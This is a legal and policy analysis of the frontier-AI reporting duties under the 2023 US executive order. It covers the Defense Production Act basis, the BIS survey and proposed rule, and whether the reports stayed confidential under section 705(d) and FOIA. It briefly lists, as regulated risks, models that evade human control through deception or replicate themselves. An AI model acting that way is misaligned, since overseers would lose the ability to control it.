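# Confidentiality and government use of frontier AI developer reports under the 2023 US executive order

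## What developers had to report and to whom

Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, mostly set tasks for federal agencies. But section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months, because President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. During that time, what the government could do with the reports depended heavily on the law behind the requirement, the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote in 1950 for industrial production.

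### The Defense Production Act

An executive order directs the executive branch, and it can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. In 2023, Congress had passed no statute that made AI developers report on their models. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes as a broad set of presidential powers over domestic industry in the interest of national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed the act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, and later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries.

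Three of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles survive. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, summarizes them: Title I lets the president prioritize certain contracts, Title III funds new production capacity, and Title VII contains various other powers. The relevant provision here is section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

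The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had this power. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. The agency used it for industrial base studies, usually at the request of the Defense Department, NASA or another agency. A typical questionnaire covers employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. One survey under section 705 aimed to trace how far critical US supply chains relied on older types of chip from Chinese manufacturers. The AI order applied the same power to AI developers.

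An executive order was attractive because it was faster than legislation. Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills in Congress, of which only a handful became law, mostly as parts of larger packages. The companies had also already agreed to some of what the order required. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) describes the order as codifying voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had made with the White House in July 2023.

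One drawback of relying on the DPA was that most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the few exceptions. Another was that the Act ties every use to national defense. Mehra, a critic of the order, accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that it serves only the Act's own purposes, which have always concerned tangible supplies, and that worries about bias or lost jobs fall outside them. That objection applies more strongly to the order's opening statements of policy than to section 4.2(a), which cites national defense and critical infrastructure and covers weapons and cyberattacks.

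### The items in section 4.2(a)

The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

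Each company had to report any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, along with the physical and cybersecurity protections meant to keep the training process safe from "sophisticated threats". It also had to state who owned and who possessed the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different, as when a cloud provider stores a customer's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which makes them the most valuable thing to steal, so this item told the government where they were and how well they were guarded.

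The remaining item for developers concerned red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in an AI system. Companies owed the government the results, plus a description of what they had done in response. The order tied this to testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write. Until the guidance existed, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had run on four subjects:

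- whether the model lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and build exploits for them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

Under this interim wording, the government could require developers to report test results but not to run tests. A developer that had never tested its model for self-replication therefore had no results to report.

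Section 4.2(a) also covered hardware, and this duty was not limited to AI developers. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if no model was being trained on it.

The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and set interim thresholds until then. Reporting covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also covered clusters whose machines were in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum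 of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum speed, a cluster at the threshold would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the main threshold. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical maximum, so in practice training would take weeks.

A nearby provision covered foreign customers who rent American cloud computing to train AI. It was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and led to a separate draft rule.

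### The January 2024 survey

The order's 90-day deadline for the Commerce Department was January 28, 2024, and BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26. BIS could survey companies before writing regulations because the DPA allows other ways of gathering information. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at a Stanford University event, and the law firm Akin summarized her remarks the same day. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) lists computing power, safety testing and ownership of the data fed to the model among the subjects of the reports. The order covers ownership of the model's weights, not the data. Three days later, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration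 Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), that developers "now must share this information" and must also report large clusters.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the reporter Josh Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could not provide that assurance. Boak (2024) also reported, in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials would be reading results from tests that each company had designed for itself.

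### The proposed reporting rule

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed standing rule in the Federal Register, and it took comments until October 11. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January questionnaire as a "pilot survey".

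The rule kept the order's main threshold for models, a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and moved models trained on biological data to a separate survey. For computing clusters, it kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. The duty to notify depended only on computing power, so developers did not first have to decide whether a model was dangerous. The rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches.

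A company would first have emailed a short notice, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15, covering any activity above the thresholds that it was carrying out or planned for the next six months. A developer planning a large training run for September, for example, would have had to report it by April 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it. If BIS wanted clarification, the company would have had seven days to respond but could have asked for more time. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop sending notices.

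The questions had to cover the order's three subjects for developers and a catch-all that BIS added. The catch-all covered other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". The Federal Register notice lists it among the things that section 4.2(a) mandates, but the order contains no such item.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or some eight weeks of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected to the frequency of reporting and asked BIS to require only annual reports.

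BIS also acknowledged that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which makes it harder to tell what the Commerce Department had received by late October 2024. The department announced then that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The announcement, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), is good evidence that companies responded but shows very little of what they disclosed, since it gives no names, number of companies or findings. If almost no existing model crossed the threshold, the test results probably came from models below it, or from a very small number above it.

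### The end of the scheme

BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it. FR Tracker, a third-party index of the Federal Register, shows the September 2024 proposal as the only document in the rule's docket. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but that entry is based on a text from November 2024. The rule is also missing from Commerce's nine entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, though this is weaker evidence because the list covers only actions under one deregulation order. The proposal most likely lapsed once the order behind it was revoked.

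Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the DPA and the delegation to Commerce in place, so a later administration could send out a similar survey without new legislation as long as Congress keeps section 705 in force. The reports that companies had already filed remained federal records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. BIS had promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the DPA.

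The following sections cover how confidential the reports were, what officials could use them for, whether they gave anyone power over a model, and whether the department was competent to judge them. They consider both the reports BIS received and the larger number the rule would have brought in.

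## What "confidential" meant under the Defense Production Act

BIS's promise of confidentiality rested on one sentence of the Defense Production Act, section 705(d). That sentence plainly barred officials from releasing AI developers' reports to the public without a special finding, but it is much less clear whether they could share the reports with other agencies, Congress or allied governments. The best evidence on those questions comes from disputes over a nearly identical sentence in US export law.

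### The wording of section 705(d)

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Section 705(d) protects information that the government obtains under section 705 if the president deems it confidential or the person who supplies it asks for confidential treatment. A company that asks does not have to show that release would harm it, and the text gives officials no power to refuse the request.

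A request for confidentiality protects a company more firmly than the president's decision does, since a later administration might try to reverse that decision. But only the supplier of the information can make a request, so if a cloud provider reported that it was storing a customer's model weights, the customer could not invoke section 705(d) itself.

The protection covers only what the government obtains under section 705, not facts that officials learn from the press or that a company volunteers to another agency outside any survey. The company can also publish its own information. For example, a developer could report its red-team results to BIS and put the same results on its website.

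Protected information "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Officials therefore cannot release it just because they believe that would help consumers or researchers. But section 705(d) does not require them to warn the company first, hear its objections or publish their reasons.

Anyone who willfully breaks the rule risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who carelessly loses a file has not broken it willfully. The penalty applies to "any person", so it could reach a contractor who passed a report to a rival as well as a federal employee. Companies that willfully refuse to report face the same maximum penalty, although their maximum fine was $1,000 until 1992. Section 705(d) does not expressly give a company the right to sue if its information gets out.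 Under section 706, the president may ask a court to order a stop to a violation, so enforcement is left to the government, which also holds the information.

Like most of the DPA, section 705(d) expires unless Congress renews it. Section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before an expiry but does not address disclosures after one. A federal appeals court faced a similar gap after the export law lapsed in 1976. In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (Robinson, 1978), the court called it a "thorny question" whether records had lost their exemption from public requests, and decided the case on another ground.

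### The 2015 survey rule

BIS published a final rule on July 15, 2015 that set out a procedure for carrying out the statute (Federal Register, 2015). The rule covered the industrial base surveys that BIS and its predecessors had run since the mid-1980s. Only two members of the public commented on the draft, and neither discussed confidentiality.

Under 15 CFR 702.3, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* (2015), BIS deems every answer to a survey confidential, and a company may also request confidential treatment. BIS may not publish or disclose an answer unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The president's power to make that determination had passed to the Under Secretary through Executive Order 13603, the same order through which BIS received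 its survey power, so the head of one bureau could lift the protection.

BIS acknowledged that a company's request for confidentiality was "likely to be redundant" when the agency already treated everything as confidential, but it kept the option because the statute provides for it. For AI developers, the request may still have been worth making. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes a survey as a request for data that supports both an assessment of an industry or technology and a corresponding study. The 2015 rule also called surveys "one-time exercises", which is a poor description of the quarterly notices in the proposed reporting rule. If anyone had disputed whether BIS's blanket treatment covered the notices, a company that had requested confidentiality could have relied on the statute alone.

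The blanket treatment protected people who could not request confidentiality themselves. Under the 2015 rule, a private non-disclosure agreement did not excuse a company from answering a survey, so a cloud provider had to give BIS the customer information it asked for even if it had promised to keep that information private. BIS deemed the whole answer confidential, including the customers' information.

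The regulation's wording was unchanged in February 2026, more than a year after Trump revoked the AI order, so the revocation did not remove the protection from reports companies had already filed.

### Classified information and trade secrets

"Confidential" is also the lowest of the three classification levels. BIS defined the word by reference to section 705(d) to distinguish it from classification under Executive Order 13526. An official needs a security clearance and a reason to see classified material, but section 705(d) requires neither. It forbids people to pass the information on but sets no standard for storing it, which affected the risk of a leak.

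A separate criminal statute, which the U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* sets out, also applied to officials who handled the reports. It overlaps with section 705(d) but differs from it on several points:

| | Section 705(d) | Trade Secrets Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can commit the offense | Any person | Federal officers and employees, and a few listed groups |
| What it protects | Anything the government obtains under section 705 and deems confidential, or that the supplier asks it to protect | Trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work", and certain business and financial data |
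| When disclosure is lawful | When withholding would be contrary to the interest of the national defense | When another law authorizes it |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine and one year in prison | Fine, one year in prison and mandatory removal from office |

A developer's training methods and security measures would probably fall under both laws. The bare fact that a company planned a large training run is less clearly a trade secret, but section 705(d) would still protect it.

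Agencies can generally choose whether to use an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, but the Trade Secrets Act independently forbids them to release business information, according to the Justice Department's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985). The ban does not apply when another law authorizes disclosure. A formal determination under section 705(d) would very likely count as authorization, because the Justice Department reached that conclusion about the matching exception in the export law.

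### Other federal agencies

Section 705(d) does not define "disclosed" or mention other agencies. The closest authority is the Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981). For records Commerce collected up to June 30, 1980, the export law used almost the same sentence as section 705(d), with "the national interest" in place of "the interest of the national defense".

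The department's lawyers concluded that this sentence barred release only to the public, so Commerce could give the records to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without a special finding. They acknowledged that the sentence could also be read to ban disclosure to anyone outside Commerce, but rejected that reading because Congress, when it debated the clause, had worried about competitors learning exporters' customers and prices.

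The lawyers also needed a law that authorized the sharing, and they relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. It let one agency give another the answers to a questionnaire if doing so was "not inconsistent with any applicable law". According to the House report on the bill, a ban on public release does not prevent sharing between agencies unless the sharing would inevitably lead to public release. Staff at the agency that receives the information face the same penalties for disclosing it as staff at the agency that collected it.

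The Paperwork Reduction Act defined a collection of information as identical questions put to ten or more persons outside the federal government. BIS sent its industrial base surveys through the review that the Act requires, but its proposed AI reporting rule might have covered fewer than ten companies. BIS might then have needed another basis for sharing the reports.

The Justice Department's *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* relies on a general presumption that federal agencies may share information freely unless Congress specifically intended to prevent it. The department's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) similarly allowed a housing-finance regulator to share companies' proprietary data with certain other financial regulators.

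The Knight First Amendment Institute (1980) lists an older opinion that supports the opposite view, in which the Justice Department found that the federal highway-safety agency had no authority to give the Federal Trade Commission information that the Trade Secrets Act protected. But that opinion dates from August 1980, before Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act, so it carries less weight for answers to a government questionnaire.

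A paragraph that Congress added to Section 705 in 1953 offers a further clue. It barred officials from disclosing the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War, "either to the public or to another Federal agency". The paragraph made exceptions for Congress and its committees and for the Justice Department, and the president could lift the ban on national defense grounds. Congress removed the paragraph in 1992.

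The 1953 wording supports the view that "disclosed", on its own, refers to the public. If the word already covered other agencies, Congress had no need to mention them. But this support is modest, because Congress may have been spelling out what it thought the word meant, and it was writing three years after the original Act about a single agency's records. The 1992 deletion adds almost no evidence, because nothing in it suggests that Congress was deciding whether agencies could share other information. The same amendments renumbered paragraphs and corrected the spelling of "subpena", and the price-control agency was long gone by then.

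BIS could probably share developers' reports with other federal agencies. The order supports this reading, since it told companies to report to "the Federal Government" and not to Commerce alone. But Justice Department opinions guide the executive branch and do not bind courts, and none of these opinions interprets section 705(d) itself.

### Congress

Baugh, Cooke and Heller (2022), in *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators*, warn companies that laws that stop agencies from publishing confidential information often make an exception for Congress. Section 705(d) has no such exception, and a 1975 dispute over the equivalent sentence in the export law shows the trouble this can cause.

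A House subcommittee under John Moss wanted reports in which US exporters had told Commerce about requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused. In a letter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Arab Boycott* (1975), he argued that the law barred disclosure "to anyone" without a finding that secrecy was against the national interest. The Attorney General agreed that the ban covered Congress, but three law professors chosen by the subcommittee disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of Attorney General Opinion Advising Secretary of Commerce* (1975) also questioned the Attorney General's reasoning.

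Morton applied the same strict reading inside the executive branch. He made formal national-interest determinations in August and October 1975 before letting Justice Department lawyers and federal prosecutors in New York see the reports. The 1981 opinion concluded that Commerce did not need such determinations to share reports with other agencies, but Morton's approach shows that the exception can be used to give one named recipient access to records on confidential terms without releasing them to everyone.

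The dispute ended in an agreement, without a ruling. On November 11, 1975, the subcommittee voted 10 to 5 to find Morton in contempt. Morton had offered the reports on a confidential basis, but Moss rejected the offer, partly because it would limit Congress's freedom to use them. On December 8, a day before the full committee was to take up the contempt charge, Morton agreed to provide the reports. Members received them in a closed session, according to the subcommittee's own account in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Arab Boycott* (1976). According to JTA's *Morton Bows to Congress Demands*, Morton accepted terms under which Congress's own confidentiality rules applied, and members approved those terms 12 to 0.

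Congress rewrote the export law in 1979. The new version gave committees with jurisdiction a right to the information on request but barred them from releasing confidential material unless the full committee found that secrecy was contrary to the national interest. Congress amended section 705 in 1992 and 2003 but did not add a similar clause to section 705(d).

BIS could cite that omission, and the Attorney General's 1975 position, as grounds for refusing a committee. But the 1981 conclusion that the export clause restricted only public disclosure weakens both arguments. The exception for Congress in the 1953 price-control paragraph does not settle the matter either, because it accompanied an explicit ban on sharing with other agencies and so may have been needed there but not in the main sentence.

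The Trade Secrets Act is less of an obstacle, because the 1981 opinion lists requests from congressional committees acting within their jurisdiction among the recognized legal grounds for disclosing business information.

### Allied governments and contractors

Elsewhere in the DPA, Congress wrote out who may receive protected information. Section 721, at 50 U.S.C. 4565, governs the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies, known as CFIUS. Its confidentiality rules, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets out, stop officials from making companies' filings public but allow disclosure in these situations:

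- in administrative or judicial proceedings;
- to Congress and its authorized committees;
- to other US government bodies and to the governments of allies and partners, as far as national security requires;
- with the consent of the parties.

A more recent part of the DPA, on investments that raise national security concerns, contains nearly the same list in its *Exemption From Disclosure* section (50 U.S.C. 4588). That section also lets the government release information when doing so is in the national security interest, including as anonymized data.

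These lists exist even though secrecy is central to investment reviews. CFIUS says it relies heavily on voluntary filings and that promising strict confidentiality encourages companies to make them. Congress evidently thought officials could keep that promise while sharing filings with committees and allies.

The comparison with the investment provisions matters most for sharing reports with allied governments. US agencies can rely on the presumption that they may share with each other, so section 705(d) does not need to list them. No such presumption covers foreign governments, and Congress named allies in the investment provisions but not in section 705(d). The safer course for BIS was therefore to get the company's consent, or a formal determination by the Under Secretary, before showing a report to an ally. Section 705(d) does not explicitly mention consent either, but a company that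 could publish the information itself would have little basis to complain.

Neither list includes contractors. A consultant whom BIS hired to analyze reports might count as part of BIS for this purpose, but none of the Justice Department opinions on sharing between agencies addresses that question. The Trade Secrets Act covers private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one federal exchange program but does not mention ordinary contractors. Section 705(d) would do more to deter a consultant from leaking, because its penalty applies to any person.

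### Four cases

Suppose first that BIS wanted to pass red-team results to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tested advanced models at NIST. This is the easiest case because the information would stay within the Commerce Department. The presumption in favor of sharing would apply, and AISI's staff would face the same penalties as BIS's. AISI would need a new legal basis to include the results in a public evaluation or send them to a foreign counterpart. It would also have to keep them separate from anything the company had given it voluntarily, which section 705(d) would not protect.

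A demand from a committee chair would be harder for BIS to answer. A chair's letter carries less legal force than a committee subpoena, so BIS could begin by offering summaries, as Morton did. If the committee insisted, the Under Secretary could determine that withholding the reports was contrary to the interest of the national defense and hand them over on confidential terms. Four committee and subcommittee chairs had accepted similar conditions for export records before 1975. If the Under Secretary refused, the 1975 dispute suggests political pressure would probably decide the matter before a court did. Companies would have reason to worry either way. One of Morton's aides thought that giving Moss the boycott reports confidentially was "tantamount to sending a press release to the Washington Post".

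Publishing an industry total could reveal individual companies' figures because there were so few companies. Suppose BIS announced that developers planned training runs totaling 5 × 10^26 operations. If only one developer had reported, the total would be that company's figure. If two had reported and one of them planned 2 × 10^26, it could subtract its own number and learn that its rival planned 3 × 10^26. Robinson noted that in the 1970s Commerce released counts of boycott requests but withheld anything that might identify an exporter. That approach worked with thousands of reports. With at most 15 AI developers, removing the names would often not be enough, since the size of a cluster or training run could identify its owner.

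Section 705(d) has no special rule for statistics, unlike the census law, which limits the use of people's answers to statistical purposes. The sensible reading is that BIS could publish totals as long as they did not reveal any company's answers. Commerce's October 2024 announcement gave no figures from the reports, so it stayed well within that limit.

Finally, the Under Secretary might want to warn the public, for example because a company's tests showed that its model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Section 705(d) allows disclosure if the Under Secretary determines that keeping the result secret is contrary to the interest of the national defense, and a biological weapons risk would easily support that determination. The determination would also provide the legal authorization the Trade Secrets Act requires. The Under Secretary could release only the facts people needed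 to protect themselves and keep the rest of the report confidential. A warning that a model gave poor medical advice or discriminated against job applicants would be much harder to justify, however serious the harm, unless officials could connect it to national defense.

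## Whether the public could obtain the reports

A report could also have become public without any decision by the Under Secretary. Anyone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and BIS could not refuse merely because it had promised confidentiality. A request for a developer's red-team results would very probably have failed. BIS's best ground for refusing was Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. Section 705(d), the basis of BIS's promise, was a much weaker ground.

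### The argument from section 705(d)

To withhold the reports under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps secret, BIS would have had to establish five things:

1. Section 705(d) is a law about withholding information from the public.
2. The reports fall within it.
3. It qualifies even though it never mentions FOIA.
4. It meets one of the two alternative tests in Exemption 3.
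5. It was in force at the relevant time.

BIS would have had little trouble showing that section 705(d) is about withholding, because the section expressly forbids officials to publish or disclose the information. The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that the exemption must appear in the statute's own words, not just in an agency's interpretation.

The reports also fall within section 705(d), because BIS demanded them under section 705 and BIS's rules deem every survey answer confidential. A requester who shared Mehra's view of the order could argue that section 705 did not authorize the demand, so BIS did not obtain the reports "under" it. A court would probably resist that argument, because accepting it would strip companies of protection for obeying an unlawful order.

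Section 705(d) does not mention FOIA because Congress wrote it in 1950, sixteen years before passing FOIA. The omission does not matter, since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 requires a specific citation to Exemption 3 only in statutes enacted after October 28, 2009. In 2015, a federal trial court refused to let immigration officials rely on a 2014 information-security law because it lacked that citation.

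Congress has renewed the DPA several times since 2009, but the renewals changed the Act's expiry date and left the secrecy clause alone, so they give a requester only a weak reply. The U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* records that the 2018 and December 2025 renewals each replaced one date with another. The reply is slightly stronger for the November 2025 renewal, which revived the Act after it had expired, but that law did not rewrite section 705(d) either.

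### The two tests in Exemption 3

In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to withhold records under a law that let an official decide based on his view of the public interest. Congress rewrote Exemption 3 the following year to overrule that decision. A statute now qualifies if it requires secrecy "in such a manner as to leave no discretion on the issue", sets "particular criteria for withholding" or refers to "particular types of matters to be withheld".

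Section 705(d) fails the no-discretion test because the Under Secretary can lift the secrecy. It is less clear whether it passes the alternative test. The best guide is *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps*, a 1978 case about an export-law sentence that closely resembles section 705(d). The American Jewish Congress had requested the boycott reports that the Commerce Department also tried to keep from a House subcommittee. Judge Robinson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the export-law sentence did not meet Exemption 3.

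One problem was the scope of the export law's secrecy sentence, which covered everything Commerce obtained under that law, including reports it might decide to demand later. The court thought an agency with that power could collect material Congress had never considered when it provided for secrecy. Red-team results for an AI model, collected under a clause from 1950, are a good example of such material. BIS could argue that section 705(d) is narrower because it covers information obtained under one section of the DPA, not a whole act. But the difference is small, because section 705 is the DPA's general power to gather information.

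A broad statute can still qualify. The D.C. Circuit had already accepted the census law, which covers all the information people supply under it, because that law bans disclosure outright. Section 705(d) is also broad, but it lets an official release the information.

The court also objected to the standard for lifting the secrecy, the "national interest", which it found as vague as the "public interest" standard that Congress had rejected in 1976. Section 705(d) uses a narrower standard, "the interest of the national defense". The court approved of a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that allowed publication only without undue risk to "the common defense and security".

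The resemblance to that clause is the best argument for section 705(d), but it is weaker than it looks. The Atomic Energy Act specifies the harm that publication might cause, while section 705(d) gives no criterion for deciding which information needs protection. It mentions national defense only as a reason to end the secrecy.

Under *Kreps*, a clause that does not qualify under Exemption 3 still forbids officials to release information voluntarily, but it cannot block a valid FOIA request. If a court treated section 705(d) the same way, BIS could not have posted a developer's report on its website but would have had to give it to a requester unless another exemption applied. According to JTA's *New Court Ruling on Arab Boycott*, the American Jewish Congress expected the 1978 ruling to open thousands of company reports. However, the court sent the case back without deciding whether other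 exemptions covered some of the information.

Requesters can file any FOIA lawsuit in Washington, so BIS could not count on avoiding the D.C. Circuit's precedent.

### The export license cases

After *Kreps*, Congress rewrote the export law's secrecy clause, and the government began to win disclosure cases. The new clause protected information obtained "for the purpose of consideration of, or concerning, license applications", unless the Secretary of Commerce found that release was in the national interest. Like section 705(d), it kept information secret until an official decided otherwise.

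The Ninth Circuit's *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987) concerned a request for the names of companies and individuals with licenses to export to the Soviet Union. Richard Lessner argued that the clause left Commerce too much discretion and covered almost everything the department collected. The court disagreed because the law presumed secrecy, limited the grounds for lifting it, and did not cover some information, such as boycott reports. It also found that Congress had meant the clause to satisfy Exemption 3.

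Section 705(d) likewise presumes secrecy and limits the reason for lifting it, so *Lessner* helps BIS on the question of discretion. But section 705(d) does not single out a narrow class of information, and Congress wrote it in 1950, so it could not have had Exemption 3 in mind. For records that Commerce had obtained by June 30, 1980, Congress kept most of the wording from *Kreps* but added that the information "shall be exempt from disclosure" under FOIA. Congress evidently did not want to rely on the old wording alone, and it has never added such a phrase to section 705(d).

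The D.C. Circuit applied the same export clause in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), although the law containing it had lapsed in 1994. The president had kept the law's rules going by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In July 1999, the Wisconsin Project had asked for records of applications to export dual-use (civilian and military) goods to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Commerce released aggregate data and withheld the details.

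The majority had "little difficulty" finding that the clause would qualify under Exemption 3 if it were in force, because it named a particular type of information. It then held that the lapse did not matter, because Congress had renewed the secrecy clause whenever it renewed the export law and had expected presidents to use emergency powers to fill the gaps. Congress had also revived the law in 2000, while the lawsuit was pending.

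Judge Randolph's dissent was blunter. He argued that Exemption 3 requires a statute, that an expired law is not one, and that an executive order cannot revive it. He added that IEEPA does not mention the secrecy of export records, and he criticized the majority for relying on the intent behind an expired law.

The dissent follows the text of Exemption 3 more closely, but the majority's decision binds trial judges in Washington, and the Eleventh Circuit had reached the same result in 2001. Both decisions rest on a clause limited to license applications, so they do not establish that a clause as broad as section 705(d) would qualify.

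### What the government's own lists contain

No court appears to have decided whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (July 2026) does not include it. The only DPA provision on the list is the clause that protects CFIUS filings, which a federal court in South Carolina accepted in 2021. The list omits both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered, so section 705(d)'s absence is not evidence that a court rejected it.

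The Justice Department's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*, which covers fiscal year 2025, lists section 705(d). Commerce relied on it four times, compared with 64 times for the export license clause. Section 705(d) lacks the asterisk that marks statutes a court has accepted. The list does not identify the records involved, and BIS uses section 705 for surveys of many industries, so the four uses do not show that anyone asked for the AI reports.

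The third list, the Commerce Department's *Exemption 3 Statutes*, also omits section 705(d). Commerce includes several statutes without citing any court decision, so the lack of a ruling cannot explain the omission. The list may be out of date, since its newest case is from 2012 and it still cites the 1979 export law.

The lists show that Commerce has used section 705(d) to deny requests, but that no court ruling supports this. If a requester had sued in Washington, section 705(d) would more likely than not have failed as a ground for withholding, because the wording at issue in *Kreps* was so similar.

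### The lapse of 2025 and the end of the order

Most of the DPA, including section 705(d), expired on September 30, 2025. A law passed in November extended the Act to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, counts the gap as a lapse, like the one from October 1990 to August 1991.

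Congress has since renewed the Act before each deadline. The annual defense bill of December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill then extended it to December 11, 2026, as shown in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a text dated August 2. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap passed the Senate 90-6 and the House 370-48 and became law in early September.

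The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026 but would expire again within days unless Congress acted. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to extend the Act to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41-0 in April, but as of mid-August it had no Senate counterpart.

Courts disagree about when an Exemption 3 statute must be in force. In 1979, a federal trial court in Washington held that the statute must be in effect when the request is filed. Under that rule, BIS could not have used section 705(d) against a request that arrived in October 2025. Other courts have applied statutes that Congress passed or revived while a case was pending, and under that approach BIS could have relied on the renewed DPA. The *Wisconsin Project* majority would probably have favored BIS once Congress had renewed the DPA.

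*Wisconsin Project* would help BIS much less if the DPA expired and Congress did not renew it. The majority relied on IEEPA and on a long series of executive orders that kept the export rules in effect between renewals, and the DPA has no comparable arrangement. BIS's own confidentiality rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, but it is not a statute. Congress made the CFIUS provisions permanent, including their secrecy clause, but left section 705 subject to expiry.

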